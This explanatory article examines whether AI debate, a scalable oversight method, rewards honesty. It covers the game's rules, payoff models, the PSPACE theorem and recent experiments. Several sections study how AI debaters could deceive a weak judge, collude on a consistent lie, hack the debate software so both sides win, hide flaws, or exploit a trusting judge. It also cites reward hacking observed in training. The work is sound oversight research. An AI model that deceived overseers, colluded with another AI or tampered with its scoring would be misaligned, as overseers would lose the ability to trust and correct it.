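# Does AI debate reward honesty when the debaters are evenly matched?

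## The debate game and the claim that honesty wins it

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge is a human, or a model weaker than the debaters, and the argument is meant to let the judge reward correct answers to questions it could not settle alone. The method relies largely on the expectation that when the debaters are about equally able, the one that misleads the judge will lose, so a system that learns to win also learns to be honest.

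The word "debate" also names a technique in which several models discuss a question and then vote on the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) rightly distinguish this technique from the debate game, because the voting technique has no judge and no loser.

### Answers that the judge cannot check

Many current AI systems are trained largely by reward. A person, or a model standing in for one, rates what the system produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, so the rater has to be able to tell good from bad. For some tasks, as Irving and colleagues point out, a person can demonstrate what the system should do. For others, such as a robot's backflip, nobody can give the demonstration but anyone can see whether the robot managed it. Rating is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice. A second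 system could point the flaws out, but it may be mistaken, and so may any objection to what it says. In a debate, the systems keep answering each other's objections until the judge has enough information to decide.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding AI systems accurately as they become more capable than the people rewarding them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a quantitative social science project. Nobody will have told the agent not to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. If it does, even an expert who reads the finished paper may see nothing wrong, and the agent will be rewarded for doing it.

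In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. They trained a model, with no opponent, to satisfy a weaker model acting as judge. Its rewards kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

### The rules

The simplest version of the game, as Irving and colleagues set it out, has five steps.

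1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

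The judge also needs instructions in plain language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because human time is expensive, they expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. After training, a user can ask a question and stop after the second step, without holding a debate.

The debaters learn by self-play, training in which a model plays against copies of itself. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength this way. In a recent experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one language model plays both parts. As "Alice" it writes a solution, and as "Bob" it criticises that solution. The judge model votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and training adjusts the shared model using both rewards. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change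 the best way to play.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice opens with Alaska, but the judge cannot tell from that answer whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and if the debate ended there, Bob would win. If the players were perfect and the judge could rank any two destinations, these two answers would be enough. Bob would name a better place than Alice's if one existed, so Alice could win only by opening with the best one.

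But Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which this judge had overlooked, and Alice takes the lead. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bob ahead again.

The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport problem, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

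Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by changing her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. Bob should then win, however pleasant Hawaii is, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule would be perverse between people who want to learn from each other. Irving and colleagues defend it because they care about debaters at the end of training, who have already found the best arguments available to them. An honest debater also does not have to be confident. Alice could claim from the start that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to show an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

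A debate leaves out most of what bears on the question, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. All the possible statements and replies form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move is good but can count the score at the end, so one game between strong players gives evidence about its opening moves. The quality of that evidence depends on the players' skill. If Bob does not know that passports can be expedited, he cannot answer the objection to Bali, and the judge chooses Alaska.

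### "Harder to lie than to refute a lie"

An honest debater argues for the answer it takes to be true, while a dishonest debater argues for an answer it takes to be false or misleads the judge along the way. A rebuttal is a reply that shows the judge a flaw in the opponent's claim or argument. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

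A debater who is honest in this sense can still be mistaken. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the word more strictly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They define honesty as giving correct answers, because they want to limit the rate of errors, whatever the cause.

Why should lying be the harder job? One reason lies in the rules. A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent made several points, whereas judges of human competitive debates penalise a speaker who leaves any point unanswered. The liar has to keep every statement defensible, and the opponent picks which one to attack. (Irving and colleagues concede that this is delicate when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if its author oversold it.)

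The other reason is that facts are consistent with one another, so a lie about one often requires more lies about others. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language announcement with the same title as the paper, describes a game in which two people debate what is in a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked, and Alice saves hers until Bob has run out of explanations. OpenAI staff played this informally and found that the honest player tended to win, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the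 liar a fair chance. This is weak evidence, and it concerns only people and photographs, but it illustrates the claim.

Irving and colleagues write that debate relies on debaters "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Debaters are well matched when they have roughly equal amounts of the skill, computing power and information that the debate requires. Self-play appears to meet this condition automatically, since both debaters are the same model.

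### Three claims in one

People who say that honesty wins debates may mean any of three things:

- An honest debater beats an equally able liar.
- Every Nash equilibrium of the game is honest.
- Training reaches such an equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither debater gains by changing its own alone. A toy version of the game shows how an honest equilibrium could follow from the honest debater's advantage. Let each debater choose only between honesty and lying, and let *p* be the probability that an honest debater beats a liar. An even match means that two debaters who make the same choice win equally often (leaving aside any advantage from speaking first or last). The first debater's chances of winning are then:

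| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 1/2 | *p* |
| Debater lies | 1 − *p* | 1/2 |

If *p* is above one half, honesty gives the better chance of winning in both columns. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does, and in the only equilibrium both debaters are honest. If *p* is below one half, lying is dominant for the same reason, and both debaters lie. The debaters are evenly matched in either case, so an even match is not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

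Real debaters can be honest or dishonest in many ways, and *p* varies from question to question. Suppose honest debaters win nine debates in ten, but most of their losses are on questions where the judge has a particular prejudice. A debater that can recognise those questions will lie on them and tell the truth on the rest. Honesty can therefore have a high average win rate even when, in equilibrium, debaters lie on the questions where the judge is weakest.

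Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build this concern into their definition. They count a debate as truth-promoting only if equilibrium play yields a correct winning answer in every possible state of the world, and they separately define a weaker property that limits the average error. Even the stricter property concerns only the winning answer, whereas Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would "tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible" in every equilibrium.

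Even if the debate game has an honest equilibrium, training may not reach it. Irving and colleagues describe how training might cycle. Both debaters could become honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. They knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge on optimal play, although it had worked well in Go and other games. Practical systems will only approximate optimal play, and they call the hope that nearly optimal debaters are also trying to be honest "far from a solid argument".

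Buhl and colleagues, who outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, therefore ask for separate proof of two things. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, in which neither debater could earn much more by switching to any other policy, however different from its current one. The second is that systems in such an equilibrium rarely give wrong answers.

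### Nobody has to lie

In the training that Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may argue for the same thing. Neither debater is assigned to fool the human. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage over courtroom argument and competitive debating because it avoids deliberately training a system to deceive.

Most experiments instead assign each debater a side. Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar in their own tests, partly because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. The rationale is that if the honest player wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would adopt it. Later experimenters kept the arrangement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), one debater argues for answer A and the other for answer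 B. The instructions to AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) include the line "You are not allowed to concede your answer". As late as October 2026, the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave one debater the true statement and the other the false one.

Such experiments measure how often an honest debater beats a liar. They don't show which answer a debater would pick if it could choose, and they may overstate honesty's advantage, because a debater told to lie may not lie as well as one that chooses to. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect named in its title, which suggests that assigning sides can give one of two otherwise equal debaters an advantage.

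Some researchers have loosened the rule. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had one debater argue for the answer it would have chosen itself and the other oppose it. Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic agree with the answer. When it agrees, both debaters can win, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues doesn't assign sides either, but Bob earns a reward only from votes against Alice's solution. When that solution is correct, he can earn a reward only by persuading the judge of something false. The original game avoids this problem because Bob can give the correct answer too.

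### The premises

Spelled out, the argument that training by debate produces honesty needs five premises.

1. The debaters' rewards are opposed, so that exposing the other's falsehood always pays. Irving and colleagues considered paying both debaters when both seem honest, and rejected the idea because the two could then collude on a consistent lie.
2. Every misleading case contains a flaw, and the opponent can find it with the computing power and information it has.
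3. The judge recognises the flaw when the opponent points it out. The judge must also see through a bogus objection to a true claim, or else the honest debater loses to an invented flaw.
4. The debaters are evenly matched, so that neither can overwhelm the other by skill alone.
5. Training finds the best play, or comes near enough to it that the conclusions about best play still hold.

An honest debater can beat a liar if the two are evenly matched, the honest one can find a flaw in the liar's argument, and the judge recognises that flaw. When the debaters' rewards are opposed, two liars are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by becoming honest and exposing the other. This argument describes the game's incentives, and it predicts how an actual model will behave only if training finds the best play.

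The premises are independent. Even when the debaters are copies of the same model, one may be unable to find the flaw in the other's argument, because constructing a bad argument can be much easier than locating what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues credit Barnes with showing in 2020 that the debate rules of the time would fail for debaters of equal but limited computing power. The original paper's proof that a fast judge can use debate to solve every problem in the large class PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

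## What zero-sum judging rewards

Zero-sum scoring gives each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Whether it also gives them a reason to tell the truth depends on the judge. The effect of changing the rewards is easier to see if the earlier toy game is scored in points instead of chances of winning. Each debater argues for either the true or the false answer to a question. If both pick the same answer, each scores 0. If they differ, the debater with the true answer scores *v* and the other scores −*v*. The first debater's score is then:

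| | Opponent picks true | Opponent picks false |
|---|---|---|
| Debater picks true | 0 | *v* |
| Debater picks false | −*v* | 0 |

As before, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to pick the true answer if *v* is positive, and the false one if *v* is negative. If *v* is zero, every pair of choices is an equilibrium.

When a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the expected score for defending the true answer against the false one is *v* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the true answer wins. *v* is 0.4 if the judge sides with the true answer in 70% of these debates, and −0.2 if the judge does so in 40%.

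This game is symmetric because the scoring is zero-sum and the debaters are equally skilled, which explains the zeros in the table. The sign of *v*, however, depends on the judge and on the arguments available for each answer. The symmetry also means that win rates in self-play provide little information, because each debater wins half the debates whether both are honest or both lie.

A real debate is slightly asymmetric because somebody has to speak first. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the debaters speak simultaneously, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged speaker extra points, as Go gives the second player 6.5. These changes make the debate fairer to both sides, but the judging can still favour a debater who lies.

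### Why the debaters do not share a reward

Training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, so Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. They decided against it because the debaters might collude. That risk arises because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so the judge can only reward what looks honest.

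The small game shows how debaters could gain from colluding. Suppose *v* is 0.4, so the truth usually wins, and each debater gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever they agree. Two liars now score 0.5 each. If one of them switched to the true answer, it would usually win but score only 0.4, so it keeps lying. Any bonus larger than *v* has this effect. Joint honesty is still an equilibrium, but joint lying is now one too, and the debaters score the same in both. Under zero-sum scoring, the two rewards always add up to the same total, so liars who cooperate have no extra reward to share.

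Irving and colleagues argue that in a repeated zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately, so debaters that remember earlier debates gain nothing by trading favours, such as overlooking a lie today in return for the same tomorrow. They acknowledge that a very capable debater could get around the scoring by hacking the software that runs the debate and having both sides recorded as winners for ever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have little reason to if the hack was about to make them both winners.

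Milder departures from zero-sum scoring can also protect lies. Vojtěch Kovařík, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 definition of truth-promoting debate, gives an example that Abram Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if the rules punish both sides for an inconclusive debate. Such a penalty, though meant to encourage clarity, would lead debaters to hide the kind of flaw that debate is supposed to reveal.

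### When a losing debater gambles

Even when debaters' rewards are strictly opposed, their behaviour can depend on whether the verdict counts only who won or also by how much. A Go player who is behind will often start a large, risky fight. This worsens the final score on average but raises the chance of winning, and a loss by forty points is no worse than a loss by one. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to gamble in the same way when a debate ends in a simple win or loss. A losing debater might gamble harmlessly, by searching for a subtle argument that could turn out to matter, or might lie.

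Their suggested remedy is a graded score. The judge gives Alice any number *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob receives −*a*. Suppose Bob is slightly behind, and honest argument would leave him with −0.2. A bold lie has a 30% chance of scoring 0.6 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.9, for an average of −0.45. If only winning counts, Bob should lie, because he would certainly lose by being honest. With graded scores he should stay honest, because −0.2 is better than the lie's average of −0.45.

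Graded scores require more from the judge, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask people for them. They note that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can replace graded scores, because a debater that is further behind will win less often. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collected from their judge model work roughly this way. Grading removes the reward for a gamble that lowers a debater's average score, but it doesn't protect against a lie that raises the average because this judge tends to believe it.

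### Interested parties with evidence

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people who each want a particular decision. The parties in their model can withhold evidence but cannot invent it, because the information they supply is verifiable.

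A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want can treat silence as a sign of bad news, so even a single party does best to disclose, and competition may not be needed. An unsophisticated decision-maker doesn't draw that inference, and competition between parties is not generally enough to make up for this. But Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for both sophistication and prior knowledge.

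Suppose a company and its neighbours are arguing before a planning officer about a proposed factory, and both have the same environmental survey. Every page helps one side or the other, so one of them will produce it, and the officer doesn't have to work out why the other side didn't. This result is encouraging for debate, whose judge is weak by design, but it depends on the parties having the same evidence, wanting opposite decisions and being unable to lie. Debaters can quote real documents, but they can also make things up. Debate therefore has to rely on the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, whereas the economic model relies on verifiable evidence.

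*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two equally informed parties with opposed interests who report on the state of the world to a decision-maker, without verifiable evidence. Either may misreport, but the penalty grows with the size of the distortion. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision-maker still learns everything, but these rely on implausible jumps in how it interprets unexpected reports. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, the parties sometimes tell the truth and sometimes don't, and the decision-maker sometimes chooses wrongly. They both reliably tell the truth only in sufficiently extreme cases.

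The result also matters for courts. An earlier model found that when evidence is fully verifiable, a contest between two parties always informs a judge better than the judge's own inquiry. Vaccari shows that the inquiry can be better when evidence is not fully verifiable. The parties in Vaccari's model report once and never answer each other, so it does not refute debate, but it does show that equal information and opposed interests are not enough by themselves. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), which also allows false reports at some loss to the source, finds that competition can restrain one source while leading the other to misreport.

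Competition can leave a decision-maker worse off even when nobody can lie. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who may each hold a separate piece of evidence and must pay to disclose it. A party whose evidence is only just worth disclosing knows that silence will leave the decision-maker with too low an opinion of its case. If there is a second party, the first expects that party's evidence to correct some of this error, so it has less reason to pay for its own disclosure. The second reasons the same way. Both may disclose so little that the decision-maker would be better off hearing from only one of them, even though they want opposite things.

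This result depends on disclosure having a cost. Kartik and colleagues find that without one, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so the decision-maker gains a second source. If hiding evidence costs money instead, adding a second party makes the first disclose more. Statements have no cost in the basic debate game, but a developer who penalised long arguments to save computing power would add one, and the game would no longer be strictly zero-sum.

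Other work is more favourable to zero-sum competition. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies parties that choose what tests to run and cannot falsify the results. Competition between them typically reveals everything, although it can reduce what the decision-maker learns when the parties have very few tests to choose from.

### A judge who trusts the first speaker

All of this assumes that the judge's behaviour is fixed, but a judge may learn from how earlier debates turned out. Suppose training has succeeded, so the first debater picks the true answer nearly every time and the second has to defend something false. A judge who knows this will expect the second debater's objections to be wrong and give them little weight. If the first debater then starts to lie, the second's objections will be sound, but the judge will still discount them. Lying was unprofitable because the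 judge was willing to side with a good objection, and successful training has reduced that willingness. In the small game, *v* was positive while the judge was suspicious and shrinks as the judge comes to trust the first debater.

Catching the first debater in one false statement may not restore the signal, because a judge who asks which answer is more likely to be true can dismiss the falsehood as a slip that does not affect the answer. Early in training, both debaters argue badly, so showing that one of them said something false is only slight evidence that the other is right. In both situations, a reasonable judge can still fail to reward the behaviour that training is meant to produce.

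Developers can hide which debater spoke first, or have both answer at the same time, so that speaking order gives the judge no reason to favour either. Two copies of one model may then keep giving the same answer, and the models learn little from such debates. Developers can discard these debates and sample new answers, or reward variety early in training.

Another response is to change what the judge decides. If the debaters disagree about a particular claim, the judge can set the main question aside and award the debate to whoever is right about that claim. A debater whose claim is proven false then loses, however much the judge trusts that debater in general. The judge can assume that a debater could have defended any undisputed claim in the remaining turns. This is a poor assumption at the start of training, when neither debater knows how to attack a false claim. Even later in training,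 it is unclear how much a judge should conclude when two incompatible answers could both survive a short debate.

### A liar who never concedes

Demski worried about a dishonest debater that refuses to stop arguing. He assumed that every dishonest argument has a sound rebuttal, but allowed that honest arguments might have convincing false rebuttals. A debater that is losing a zero-sum debate gains nothing by conceding, so it can answer each refutation with another false rebuttal until time runs out. If the judge believes whoever spoke last, this gives the dishonest debater perhaps an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss.

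He therefore proposed a game that is not zero-sum. The judge scores each reply. If a rebuttal seems decisive, the debater who made it gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0 for that turn. In his example, a person has found a $100 bill and one system recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person's next flat might not allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. It gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are health-conscious, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second then concedes, and both finish on −1.

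The larger penalty is meant to make conceding worthwhile. Suppose the opponent can refute a false rebuttal whenever the debate continues, and let *q* be the chance that the debate ends first. With a penalty of 1, the false rebuttal earns 1 − (1 − *q*) = *q* on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is negative when *q* is below 0.5. If *q* is 0.1, these averages are 0.1 and −0.8.

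Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the penalty also discourages honest objections. If the first debater lies, the second can earn one point by exposing the lie but risks losing two if the first has another convincing lie ready. The second may prefer to concede, which lets the original lie stand. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. His scoring works only if a sound rebuttal has less than a 50% chance of drawing a false but convincing reply.

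Shah argued more broadly that changing the scoring rule would not solve the problem. If every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. If the debate instead lasts long enough for an honest debater to reach a point that has no convincing reply, that debater wins even if the liar keeps arguing, so ordinary zero-sum scoring is sufficient.

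Demski conceded in a note added to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that he had not provided much of an argument for non-zero-sum scoring, and he agreed in the comments that its benefit depended on assumptions under which debate looked hopeless anyway. He still suspected that convincing replies to honest arguments always exist, but thought they might be much harder to find than honest rebuttals, in which case training could favour honesty.

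Part of his worry remains after the concession. In a zero-sum debate where the first speaker has already given the true answer, the second loses whether it concedes or lies, so it has no reason to prefer conceding. Shah accepted this and pointed out that a developer could still use the first speaker's answers. But the two speakers are usually the same model, and a habit of lying whenever the other speaker has already given the true answer doesn't reduce that model's reward in equilibrium, and increases it if opponents sometimes miss a lie.

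### Letting the debaters agree

A developer could drop the contest instead of adjusting the scores. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to settle their disagreement together and compared the results with debate. They took difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections and kept the 620 that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. In the cooperative version, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the point behind their disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns. In the debate version, each model has to defend its original answer throughout. A weaker model reads the discussion and chooses the final answer.

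The judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate. One of the two models was always right, so tossing a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Accuracy after debate also varied widely between question sets. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, it was 63.9% on one collection of graduate-level science questions and 34.7% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection. If the judge nearly always chose one of the two answers, *v* was about 0.28 on the first set and −0.31 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4 had the right answer about twice as often as GPT-4o, so these debaters were not evenly matched. Neither was lying, because each defended what it had originally believed.

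Jiang and colleagues grouped the judges by how well they answered without help. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreed answer. This comparison uses only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges hardly differed in ability on the questions kept for the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The overall result comes from only these two pairs, and the average gain from cooperation was 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.3 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

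Simpler methods also did well. Showing the judge both models' arguments, without any exchange between the models, gave 57.0% accuracy, better than debate. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it also beat cooperation, by 59.3% to 56.5%. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6% overall, although nobody would know in advance which model was better.

The experiment does not test the effect of training models under the cooperative rules. Jiang and colleagues used existing models without further training and assumed they would follow instructions and reason in good faith. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, sometimes on the wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. If training rewarded both models whenever such a judge approved their answer, the models could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing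 on any answer.

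## How a lie is refuted when computing power is unlimited

Opposed rewards give a debater a reason to expose a lie, but to win, the debater also needs a rebuttal that the judge can check. This is difficult when the lie is about something too large for the judge to examine. The usual solution is decomposition, or splitting a claim into smaller claims that are meant to support it. If the original claim is false, either one of the smaller claims is also false or together they don't support the original. The opponent points to the fault, and the debaters keep splitting that part until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

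### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen. Alice must say how many primes each half of the range contains, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half in the same way. The debate might go like this:

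| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four splits, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

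Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it. Her two counts have to add up to 7 and the true counts add up to 6, so at least one of hers must be wrong. If she had said 6 at the start, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob could not have won.

Doubling the range adds only one split. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, the debate takes 100 splits. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion. The judge still only adds pairs of counts and tests one number.

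Bob's job is much harder, because he must know which count is wrong at every split. If he disputes 1–8, where Alice's count of 4 is right, she can defend it truthfully to the end and win with a false total. If Alice always puts her error in only one half and Bob guesses which half each time, his chance of finding it is one in 16, and with 100 splits it is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

### The PSPACE theorem

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. Three classes matter here:

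- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. Filling in a very large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed one is easy.
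- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one, because a computer can test the numbers one by one and remember only the running total.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP or P, although nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that can judge a debate with polynomially many statements so that perfect play gives the right answer.

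The proof is easiest to follow by adding one statement at a time. Call the judge *H* and the question *q*. With no debate, *H* answers the question alone, which covers the problems in P. Now let Alice make one statement *x* to persuade *H* to say yes. She succeeds if a suitable *x* exists, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there exists". This covers NP, with *x* as the proof. If Bob can reply with a statement *y* that makes *H* say no, Alice needs an *x* that survives every possible reply. This is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another symbol, alternating between ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob:

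∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with polynomially many statements, which is a standard textbook result. If the formula is true, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her a good response to whatever Bob says, and so on until *H* says yes. If the formula is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps him winning. So under perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. The claim that Black can win a game of Go has the same structure: Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has another move, and so on until Black wins on the final score.

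The halving method from the prime example also shows why the theorem holds. A computation in PSPACE may run for exponentially many steps, but its memory at any moment is small enough to write down. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end, and Bob disputes one half. They keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step, which the judge can check.

A debater can refute a lie by pointing to a false step only if each step has one right outcome. Suppose Alice reports a simulation of 1,000 coin tosses that produced 900 heads. Any single toss could have come up heads, so Bob cannot point to a false step. He could object that the total is wildly improbable, but Irving and colleagues doubt that misleading simulations can always be detected this way. The theorem holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues think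 real systems probably could not learn the resulting game.

The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and the two inputs. For a calculation with *m* steps, that is at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

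Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits when the question is a million bits long, however hard the problem. That number is closer to the minimum than to what is needed in general. Their formula gives 43 bits, which is still few, if the judge's calculation takes a trillion steps.

### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, the judge can be chosen to suit the problem and never errs. A human judge can't be chosen that way, and a single mistake can reverse the result. If the judge in the prime debate thinks 15 is prime, Alice wins with a false total, even though Bob found her error.

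The theorem also assumes perfect play. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this may require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a post that compares oversight methods by the problems they could solve, argued that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P. They therefore cannot play the equilibrium strategies that the safety arguments assume, so those arguments don't show that any real system is safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen under perfect play, just as it is useful to know that a learning algorithm can be proven to find the best policy with unlimited resources. Both points seem right. If honesty lost even under perfect play, there would be little reason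 to try debate, but winning under perfect play doesn't guarantee that honesty would win between weaker players.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They think the theorem shows that, in principle, a weak judge does not have to limit what the debaters can usefully learn.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The PSPACE theorem doesn't need a separate assumption of truthfulness, because under perfect play the debater defending the right answer wins. Perfect play by both debaters also implies equal ability. But because the theorem assumes perfect play, it doesn't cover debaters who are evenly matched and imperfect.

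### Pinning down a liar

The prime debate works only because Alice gives both counts before Bob chooses which one to dispute. If she could change them afterwards, she could always defend a true count and keep her false total. If Bob disputed 9–16, she could say she had meant 2 primes there and 5 in 1–8. If he disputed 1–8, she could claim 4 there and 3 in 9–16.

A debater who attacks an argument has to make commitments too. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says it is wrong and names the lemma that contains the first mistake. Bob replies that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice cannot reject the theorem or anything it rests on, because by naming the first mistake she accepted everything before it. The dispute narrows to a single inference, which the judge may be able to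 check without knowing what all the terms mean.

Irving and colleagues measured the effect of commitment in their 2018 experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image hidden from the judge. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to 4 or 6 in total. They could choose any pixel that was not blank, but could not lie about it. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a false one.

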